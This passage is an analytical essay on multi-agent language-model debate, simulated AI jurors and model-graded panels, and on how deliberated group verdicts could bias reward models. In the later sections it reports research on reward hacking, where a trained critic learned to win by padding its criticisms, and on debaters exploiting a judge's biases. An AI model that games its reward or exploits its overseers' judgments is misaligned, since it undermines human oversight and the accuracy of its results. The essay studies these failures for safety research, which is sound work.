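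In 77 percent of the Llama runs, at least one copy's probability for the correct disease rose more than ten percentage points above the highest probability any copy gave at first, compared with 23 percent for Qwen3 and 27 percent for gpt-oss. Averaging the first answers could never produce such a rise. Pokharel and Dantu suggest that each copy moves towards an underlying answer of its own, whatever the others write, though this theory predicted new runs well only for Llama. If they are right, a copy might move just as far alone. Llama was also the least accurate model, ranking the correct disease first in 43 percent of runs, compared with 57 percent for each of the others.

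### Blame verdicts and the order of speaking

Groups of different models add another complication, because some models change their answers far more readily than others. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used 1,000 disputes that had most divided users of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated the disputes in pairs, with five possible verdicts on who was at fault and up to four rounds to agree. The two models in each pair answered the first round independently, which provided a baseline for each model.

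GPT-4.1 and Gemini agreed immediately on 53.6 percent of the disputes, agreed later on 29 percent and never agreed on the rest. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only six of the 1,000 debates, while Gemini did so in 412. Gemini must therefore have switched to GPT-4.1's original verdict in at least 284 of the 290 later agreements. GPT-4.1 had initially cleared the person asking in 84.9 percent of disputes and Gemini in only 50.9 percent, so discussion probably made the joint verdicts more lenient. The fact that GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict could explain this shift, even if leniency is no easier to argue for.

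GPT-4.1 was much more likely to follow another model's verdict when the models answered in turn. Nearly 90 percent of debates ended in the first round when Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 second, compared with only 40 percent when the order was reversed. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that each earlier verdict in the same round multiplied the odds of GPT-4.1 choosing that verdict by 9.2. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and about 1 for Claude, so earlier verdicts hardly affected Claude.

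The instructions also affected the results. By default, the researchers told the models to give priority to finding the correct verdict. When told to give agreement equal weight, all three models changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often. When told to concentrate on persuading their opponent, the models changed their verdicts less and agreed less often. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

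### Mock juries made of models

Some experiments have simulated a jury. Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, recreated the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which a lone juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit a young man of murder. Twelve copies of GPT-4o or Llama 4 Scout played the jurors, each with a character's job, prejudices, way of speaking and main arguments. In most runs, Ersoz assigned their first votes, eleven guilty and one not guilty. The jurors voted every twelve turns, and a run ended as a hung jury after three consecutive votes without a change.

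Seventeen of the 18 runs ended that way, and the other ended in acquittal. The table shows the average number of votes that changed per run, with three runs in each condition.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned first votes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No assigned first votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Assigned first votes, plus an instruction to weigh all evidence fairly | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Human juries tend to reach the verdict favored by the majority on the first ballot, but here neither the majority nor the lone dissenter usually prevailed. The roles may be part of the reason, since a model that faithfully plays a prejudiced juror should be hard to persuade. Ersoz attributes the difference between the models to GPT-4o's heavier training on human feedback, but the two models differ in many other ways, and three runs per condition are too few to settle the matter.

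Models can reach unanimity in other settings. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a mock trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok deliberated and acquitted a Black teenager of robbery. A judge had found the defendant guilty in the real case on which it was based. One trial cannot show whether the discussion affected the verdict.

### Panels that grade other models' answers

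Developers also use models to grade other models' answers, and those grades can be used in training. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared grading by a single model, by a pair that debated and by a panel that did not debate. The models scored pairs of answers to the same question, with 480 pairs from one benchmark and 439 from another.

In the debates, a judge scored the answers, a critic responded, and the judge could revise its scores over three rounds. The researchers encouraged the critic to disagree. In the panels without debate, several models scored the answers separately, and another judge read their assessments and then chose one or wrote its own.

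The researchers made changes that should not affect the verdict, such as swapping the order of the answers, padding one of them or adding a claim that most people preferred one. This meant they did not need to know which answer was better. They also tested whether asking the judge to reason through the task first changed its verdict. The table shows how often the verdict on the first benchmark stayed the same after a swap. In these debates, the critic was a copy of the judge. In the last column, the judge wrote its own verdict after reading separate assessments from all four models.

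| Judge | Alone | After one round of debate | After three rounds | After reading four separate assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 81.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% | 81.9% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen | 77.2% | 69.6% | 70.2% | Not tested |

Consistency fell after the first round of debate in all nine pairings of judge and critic, for every kind of change and on both benchmarks. Panels without debate were roughly as consistent as a single judge. The drop after debate resembles the Phoenix result that deliberating juries were more erratic than the medians of their members' private figures.

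Ma and colleagues interpret the drop as amplified bias, but it could also be noise. If repeating a debate with nothing changed gave a different verdict 15 percent of the time, consistency would be 85 percent even without bias. Running each debate twice on identical materials would show how much of the drop is noise. The instruction to disagree may also have led judges to change verdicts that were right the first time.

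Debate made verdicts less stable in some cases, but it helped when the critic was a model that the researchers had modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency when the answers were swapped rose to 83.1 percent after three rounds. Discussion can apparently reduce a bias if one participant does not share it.

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) has a critic and a defender argue over whether an answer is safe. It limits them to five relevant aspects of safety because small models tend to drift off topic in long exchanges. *Gradual Vigilance and Interval Communication* (2024) reports that its form of debate outperformed single models on tests of usefulness and harmlessness. That result is compatible with Ma and colleagues' findings, since debate could improve the average answer while making individual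 verdicts less stable.

### Simulated jurors as evidence about people

Lawyers and researchers want to use language models as cheap substitutes for mock jurors. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, September 2026) tested 20 models on 500 invented criminal cases. Each model played twelve jurors with different backgrounds and political views, and judged each case with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. This produced about 432,000 decisions, which Wu scored from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious crimes.

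The statement left between 68 and 86 percent of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. The average verdict became harsher in 15 of the 20 models, but the changes were small, ranging from 0.55 points milder to 0.59 points harsher. Simulated jurors were more lenient towards defendants whose background suited their politics, and conservative jurors were harsher than liberal ones.

Wu notes that these patterns resemble findings from research on people. But GPT-5.4 wrote both the cases and the juror profiles, and the profiles gave each juror's politics as a number. The models may therefore have reproduced common beliefs about how conservatives and liberals behave. The jurors also never talked to each other, so the study offers no evidence about deliberation.

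In direct comparisons, language models have matched people's judgments poorly. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating four pieces of evidence were, from 0 to 10. They then asked three models to predict each person's ratings from their sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education. The average error was 2.52 points for GPT-4.1, 2.93 for Gemini 2.5 and 3.36 for Claude Sonnet 4. People's ratings differed from the group's average by 2.03 points on average, so guessing the group's average for everyone would have been more accurate than all three models. Claude's ratings were too low by 2.34 points on average, and Gemini's were too high by 0.81. Training another model on the human ratings improved its accuracy considerably.

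Simulated jurors may also vary too little. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, Sun, Zappala and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to repeat a 2023 mock-jury experiment. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models showed many of the same biases as people, but less random variation and more reluctance to convict. Schweitzer and Salerno (2025), quoted in Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case*, report that commercial simulated jurors gave predictions that differed from human decisions, from one another and from their own earlier answers. Consistency evidently depends on the model and the task.

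Variation in simulated jurors' figures matters because disagreement over dollars is central to the human findings. Jurors who all write similar figures have few high or low amounts to argue over. The models' training data also probably covers jury research, including the severity shift. If a simulated jury raised its award, it might be reproducing a published result, which would not be independent evidence that human juries do the same.

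### Why a panel of models is not a jury

The human findings are an equally uncertain guide to models. Six people drawn at random from a county bring different experiences to a case. Models are likely to make some of the same mistakes as one another, because copies of one model have identical training and models from different companies have learned from much of the same text.

By a standard formula, if the errors of *n* members have an average correlation of *r*, averaging their answers reduces error only as much as averaging the answers of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent members would. Six members are equivalent to about 1.7 independent members at a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.2 at a correlation of 0.8. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all six share, and a majority vote can strengthen it.

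Social pressure may also affect models differently than it affects people. GPT-4.1 almost never yielded to the other model when both answered at once, but it often copied a verdict it had just read, so a panel's result could depend on which model answers first. People yield to each other too, but a developer can reverse a model's behaviour by changing the order in which the models answer or a line of the instructions. A finding about one panel may therefore not apply to the same models under another prompt, or to their next versions.

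### A severity-shift test for models

The nearest existing test with dollar awards took place at a lawyers' conference in Nashville in March 2026. Reeves and Yeykelis (2026), in *The Future of Litigation Research*, compared a human mock jury with 100 simulated jurors in a case about a woman hurt on a mechanical bull and in a later crash. She sought punitive damages as well as money for pain and suffering. Both juries favoured the defendant. If forced to make an award, the human jury would have given slightly more than $50,000 and the simulated one $200,000.

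Reeves and Yeykelis describe the two results as generally in agreement, despite the fourfold difference in money. Yeykelis runs the company behind the software. The software tried 10,000 combinations of jurors, so the exercise is closer to a set of statistical juries than to deliberation. Reeves and Yeykelis say the simulated jurors can also talk to each other, but report no awards from before and after a discussion.

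*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) examined how groups of people, rather than groups of models, divided a donation budget among charities. Language models that guided the discussions changed some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points.

A proper test could use the fifteen Phoenix cases with the same profits and compensation but new names and details, to make models less likely to recognise them. Each model would rate the deserved punishment from 0 to 8 in one conversation and set a dollar award in another, with no memory of the first. Unlike in Phoenix, each model would make both judgments privately before any discussion.

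Panels of six would then discuss each case and agree on a rating or an award, again in separate conversations. Some panels would contain copies of one model, and others would contain different models. The researchers would vary the speaking order and the wording of the instructions. They would also record any refusals, since some models that Harrington and Stillwell tested declined to act as jurors. After the discussion, each member would again answer privately. For comparison, single models would reconsider their own answers for as many rounds as the panels talked.

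The deliberation shift measure (DSM) would show where each verdict ranked among the members' first answers. If those answers were nearly identical, as they might be for copies of one model, even a tiny increase could give a DSM of 100 percent, so the researchers should also report each award as a multiple of the median first answer.

If groups of models shifted as human juries do, discussion would raise their dollar awards in both mild and serious cases but lower their ratings in mild ones. If models raised their awards just as much when they reconsidered alone, the cause would be further reasoning rather than discussion. If the direction of the shift depended on which model spoke first, the cause would be the procedure rather than an advantage of arguments for severity over arguments for leniency.

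With 30 panels per case, the test would have 450 verdicts on each scale. If discussion had no consistent direction, about half of the verdicts that moved would end up above the median. If the verdicts were also independent, that share would rarely differ from half by more than five percentage points by chance. But panels of the same model judging the same case may produce largely the same verdicts, so the 450 could provide much less evidence than 450 independent verdicts would. Adding new cases and different models would help more than running the same panels again.

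## What follows for training AI on group verdicts about values

A severity shift can enter an AI model only if a developer trains the model on verdicts that groups reached through discussion. According to OpenAI's documents from 2025 and 2026, the company instead writes principles for its models and revises them partly in response to people who rate answers separately, without discussing them.

### How OpenAI collects public views

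OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave, combining general values with explicit rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public feedback as one way to improve the document. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 individuals each reviewed examples of model behaviour and proposed rules.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects on which people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience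 and conspiracy theories. Researchers used some of these disagreements to propose changes to the Spec, and OpenAI adopted only some of the proposals.

The rankings therefore influenced the written principles, and OpenAI does not describe using the rankings directly as rewards. Only its own staff deliberated, weighing the public's preferences against safety policy and practical limits. OpenAI acknowledged that participants had compared answers without weighing trade-offs between principles, and said it would need more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes.

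The same participants also rated written criteria for a good answer, again separately. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released those ratings as a dataset for studying disagreement and measuring how models behave.

Other developers may work differently, and groups have discussed how AI should behave. In 2023, 393 people in the United States discussed questions such as how human-like chatbots should be in the Meta Community Forum. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports that the forum measured participants' opinions before and after discussion. Unlike a jury, the forum did not have to reach a single verdict.

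The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* poses as an open question whether models would be better aligned if raters discussed their preferences first. But the agenda assumes that each output has a quality someone could in principle know, so even a clear answer might not apply to contested values.

### From a verdict to a reward

Suppose a developer trained a reward model on jury awards and collected 100 verdicts on the molten sulphur case from Phoenix. The median deliberating jury awarded $10 million, and the median juror had privately favoured $1.5 million. A rough calculation (not the researchers' own) of what the extra data would achieve assumes that awards are log-normal, with the standard deviations estimated earlier (1.54 for deliberating juries and 0.97 for statistical ones), and that statistical juries centre on the median juror's figure.

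Averaging 100 verdicts on the logarithmic scale divides each standard deviation by ten. The developer's estimate of the typical award would usually fall between $7.4 million and $13.5 million with deliberating juries, and between $1.2 million and $1.8 million with statistical juries. With 10,000 verdicts, both ranges would be very narrow, but their centres would still differ by a factor of almost seven, because more data averages out the random differences between juries without reducing the shift.

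Random spread is harmless only if the developer averages on a suitable scale. A reward model trained to minimise squared error in raw dollars will predict the mean award, and a few enormous awards pull the mean upward. For a log-normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the mean is the median times *e*^(*σ*²/2). That factor is about 3.3 for deliberating juries and 1.6 for statistical ones, so the model would predict about $33 million if trained on deliberating juries and $2.4 million if trained on statistical ones. The log-normal curve probably exaggerates the highest awards, but any long upper tail would have a similar effect.

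Training another model to score well with the reward model can make a bias worse, because that model may find outputs that exploit the bias. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports this effect on mathematics problems, where the researchers could check the answers. A weaker model judged the solutions, and its verdicts served as rewards. As training continued, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

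Kenton and colleagues asked the judge about each solution eight times and averaged its votes. This reduced the noise in the reward but could not remove mistakes the judge made every time.

### Amounts and rankings

Developers often collect comparisons instead of numbers. A standard reward model gives each answer a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change its predictions. If deliberation multiplied every award by five, a reward model trained only on which of two companies should pay more would not learn the increase, because the comparisons would stay the same.

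In Phoenix, deliberation increased awards by amounts that varied from case to case and also widened their spread, so it could still affect comparisons. The table gives another rough estimate, under the same assumptions, of how often one jury would award more in the less serious case than a second jury would in the more serious one.

| Usual order | Ratio of medians, jurors | Ratio of medians, juries | Reversals, statistical juries | Reversals, deliberating juries |
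|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds (molten sulphur) above Smith (circus shooting) | 6 | 10 | 10 percent | 14 percent |
| Glover (allergy pills) above West (wheelchair lift) | 2 | 4 | 31 percent | 26 percent |

The difference between the logarithms of two log-normal awards also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of *σ*√2. For Smith and Reynolds, the median deliberating juries' awards differ by a factor of ten, which is a difference of 2.30 in natural logarithms. Dividing 2.30 by 1.54 × √2, or 2.18, gives 1.06, and about 14 percent of a bell curve's area lies more than 1.06 standard deviations below the centre.

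Deliberation moved the typical awards further apart in both pairs, which makes reversals rarer, but it also made awards more variable, which has the opposite effect. The variability mattered more for Smith and Reynolds, so reversals became modestly more common there, while the wider gap made them modestly rarer for West and Glover. The amounts changed far more. Deliberation doubled the median award in West, quadrupled it in Glover and Smith, and raised it almost sevenfold in Reynolds.

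Comparisons would be less reliable if discussion raised awards more for some kinds of misconduct than for others. Suppose jurors privately favour $2 million for a fraud and $1 million for an injury, and discussion doubles the fraud award but multiplies the injury award by five. The juries would award $4 million for the fraud and $5 million for the injury, reversing the jurors' private ranking. The Phoenix experiment used only injury cases, so it cannot show whether this happens.

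The calculation also infers its comparisons from separate awards. A group that discussed two answers directly might have a different bias, such as a preference for whichever answer sounds more compassionate or more cautious. Comparisons avoid the problem of an open-ended scale, but one answer may still be easier to argue for.

### What a debater learns from a biased judge

AI debate could train systems to exploit the advantage of arguing for a higher penalty, because each debater's reward depends on the judge's verdict. Suppose two AI systems each propose a penalty for a company, and the judge picks the proposal closer to the figure the judge favors after hearing the arguments. If the arguments always make that figure four times what it would otherwise have been, a debater that proposes the higher figure will beat one that proposes the original. Training would push both systems to propose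 higher penalties, and neither could gain by arguing for less.

Nobody appears to have tested this with punitive damages, but experiments show that judges respond to features of a debate that are unrelated to the right answer. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and choose between two suspects. In most debates, one side used a persuasive technique: extra length, professional jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. The researchers sometimes gave the technique to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect.

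The techniques moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experiment was too small to establish the effect of any single technique. The figure may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only debates in which the technique had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges.

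Only 30 percent of people correctly identified which side was using a technique. They chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Warning judges about a technique might therefore help, but the people who noticed it may have been more careful readers anyway.

Both sides in a debate can use jargon or write at length, and the effects may then cancel out. Rhetorical asymmetry, the advantage of arguing for a higher penalty over a lower one, is harder to neutralise because only one side has it.

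Kenton and colleagues found that training can produce such exploitation without any instruction to use it. They added a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limiting each criticism to 150 words stopped this. Accuracy with debate then peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent when the judge read solutions alone, and did not decline with further training as it had before. The researchers still think a debater will probably learn to exploit its judge unless developers restrict it, and they note that short criticisms can leave out useful detail.

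Debate can also help people correct mistaken beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Among those who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

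Some participants then discussed the debate in small groups for up to ten minutes. Reading the debate had raised their accuracy from 52 to 63 percent, and after the discussion it was 62.2 percent. Voting without discussion gave 62.5 percent, or 65.3 percent when votes were weighted by confidence. These questions had correct answers, so the gains from debate may not carry over to values. But if further discussion adds nothing even when members could recognise a correct answer, a developer needs a specific reason to expect it to improve a moral judgment.

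Research on controversial claims mostly uses questions with checkable answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) considered how debate affects judges with different prior beliefs, and argued that test questions should be verifiable. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) instead used questions without a known answer. When the models could choose a side, they tended to defend the position that suited the judge's described persona over the one that matched their own prior beliefs. When they spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

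In the detective debates, judges instead favoured the first speaker. They chose correctly 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the same speaking order throughout each one, so differences between the stories could account for part of the gap.

### Can a debate work around a judge's errors?

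In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose AI debate, considers how to design a debate for a judge who is consistently wrong on some questions. He separates random errors, which a developer can remove by asking the same question repeatedly, from systematic errors, which require asking different questions.

He assumes that people answer at most a small share *ε* of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may replace the human judge's answers with his own on up to a share *ε* of the questions. If Alice can still win, her argument does not depend on a few answers that might be wrong.

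The assumption may fail in two ways. First, Irving points out that trained debaters may steer the discussion towards unusual questions, where people make far more mistakes than usual. Second, if severity had a general advantage, the errors would not be rare. In Phoenix, 83 percent of non-zero awards exceeded the jury's median. If the whole shift were an error, Bob would need permission to replace most of the answers about amounts, and hardly any argument that relied on them could survive.

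In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure *ε* when no correct answers are available. One suggestion in reply was to compare ordinary answers with those from larger teams of experts who have more time. For a question of value, that would only show whether experts agree with other people.

### The case for treating the shift as moral learning

Calling the severity shift an error assumes that jurors' private figures were better than the verdict, and no one can show that they were. A juror who writes down $1 million after watching a short video may have given the amount little thought. Another juror may then point out that the company earns more than $100 million a year and would hardly be affected by the loss. If everyone had overlooked this when choosing their private figures, discussion would correct a mistake that a model trained on those figures would learn.

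Such a correction could apply to every case, so a general shift does not prove that rhetoric caused it. People might consistently underestimate how much money it takes to affect a large company, just as they might consistently be too impressed by calls for severity.

Some researchers already treat changes of opinion after discussion as a standard for judging AI. Hewitt and colleagues used results from deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answer questions privately, read balanced material, talk in small groups, question competing experts, and then answer privately again. The researchers argue that people can accept this process as legitimate without agreeing on which way opinions should move.

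Hewitt and colleagues compared those polls with conversations between 4,088 people and six AI models about 65 policy proposals. On average, people's opinions tended to move in the same directions after talking to a model as they had in the polls. But the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and the AI conversations did not. The researchers do not recommend training models to reproduce the polls' results, partly because a model could produce the same change in opinion in a very different way.

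The Phoenix juries lacked some of the features that make deliberative polls a persuasive standard. They were randomly assigned and heard from both sides, but nobody presented evidence about the effects of different penalties. They also had to agree on one answer, while members of a deliberative poll can keep disagreeing. A verdict reached this way may be a compromise that few jurors would defend in private.

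The jurors' ratings are also hard to explain as moral learning. In two of the milder cases, discussion lowered the average punishment rating but raised the median award. If jurors had learned that the company deserved less punishment, they should not have increased its penalty. They could also have learned something about money, such as how little $75,000 means to a large company, but then the verdict would combine a moral judgment with a factual one. A developer could give everyone that fact without having them discuss the case.

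### Tests that could separate learning from procedure

A developer who wanted to use deliberated verdicts could first check whether they respond to reasons, most simply by changing the facts of a case. If the company knew about a danger in one version and could not have known in another, discussion should widen the proportional difference between the two awards. If discussion raises both by the same proportion, jurors have probably responded to something other than the company's knowledge. A general mistake about money would produce the same result, so half of the groups should receive clear information about the company's finances before giving their private figures. If the shift disappears in those groups, jurors had probably been learning about the value of the money.

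Changing the speaking order is a stricter test, because it should have no effect. The developer could have many groups judge the same case and choose at random whether the member with the highest or the lowest private figure speaks first in each group. If the typical verdict is $8 million in one order and $2 million in the other, neither figure is a good record of what the members value. The same applies to small changes in the instructions.

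A third test is to ask members again in private, immediately after deliberation and several weeks later. A shift that soon disappears is unlikely to be learning, though a lasting shift doesn't prove that members learned something. The liberal and conservative groups in Colorado also became more extreme in private, in opposite directions.

The developer could also have other people read the reasons given in a discussion, with names and figures removed. If their private awards rise as much as the group's did, the arguments probably caused the shift. Another group could read the same reasons alongside equally strong replies. If the shift persists, it is more likely to be a considered judgment, though the people writing the replies might miss the best ones.

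A verdict could pass all these tests and still be wrong, since a widely shared prejudice can respond to facts and last for years. But failing a test can be informative. In particular, developers should not use a verdict as a training label if it depends on who speaks first.

### Collecting judgments from groups

Developers should at least collect private ratings from each member before and after a discussion. The ratings take each person a few minutes, and without them a developer cannot tell whether the discussion changed members' minds or only produced an agreement. Members must give their first ratings before they hear anyone else's view.

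For many questions, the median of private ratings is a better use of money than a discussion. Participants in Texas usually judged ten short cases within 45 minutes, or about four and a half minutes each. At that rate, six people would need a total of about 27 minutes of paid time to judge a case privately, and a half-hour discussion would add 180 minutes. The same 207 minutes of paid time would cover 46 private judgments. Based on the earlier estimate of how much single jurors vary, the 90th percentile of medians from groups of 46 would be less than three times the 10th percentile, compared with about 52 times for deliberating juries. This is a rough estimate, and longer cases would take more time to read, but the advantage is large.

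A median still reproduces any bias that most raters share. Weighting by confidence gave the highest accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment, but it would not necessarily help here. A person who is confident about a factual question may know the answer, while confidence about a moral question may only reflect how angry the person is. Weighting by confidence could then give outraged members the same extra influence they may have in a discussion.

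Numerical ratings need a scale with reference cases, for the same reasons as in the jury experiments. A rater could compare an AI answer with several examples that already have scores. This takes little effort once the examples exist, but the developer should publish them and test whether another set changes the results.

If a group deliberates, it should hear a capable advocate for each side, with equal time and a varied speaking order. On a question of amount, each advocate should propose a figure and explain its consequences. Figures from both sides may have limited the increase in the price-fixing case. AI systems could provide such advocates cheaply, but they could also misrepresent the people they claim to speak for. A student in Fulay and Roy's study suggested that the software list missing points instead of inventing people to express them.

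Several independent groups are better than one, because differences between their verdicts show how much a verdict depends on who is in the group. Averaging the verdicts would reduce that noise but leave any shift the groups share. Using several groups is also expensive, since ten groups of six people, with each group talking for half an hour, would take 30 hours of paid time for a single question.

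The developer should also keep the spread of ratings, because two questions can have the same median even if raters nearly all agree on one and are bitterly divided on the other. A reward model trained only on the median will treat the two questions alike, but one trained to predict the full distribution of ratings can identify the divisive one. The developer can then decide openly whether the AI model should take a position, present several views or let the user choose.

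Hitzig and colleagues show how much a summary can leave out. Their full dataset has about 15 criteria per prompt, which participants rated from −10 to 10, and some conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to several wives) in rural Senegal, one positively rated criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt and leaves out both of these.

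When the researchers tested both versions on new answers, each matched the public's overall order for about three quarters of the pairs. The shorter version therefore predicted majority preferences almost as well as the longer one, even though it left out much of the disagreement. Storing the full set costs little more, since the developer has already paid for the ratings.

A developer could combine these methods by collecting private ratings on every question and holding discussions on a small random sample of them. If discussion changed the ratings on some subject, and the change did not depend on speaking order and lasted when members rated again in private, the developer would have a reason to pay for more discussion of that subject. The training data should include members' private ratings from before and after discussion, so that later researchers can separate the shift from members'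 initial views.
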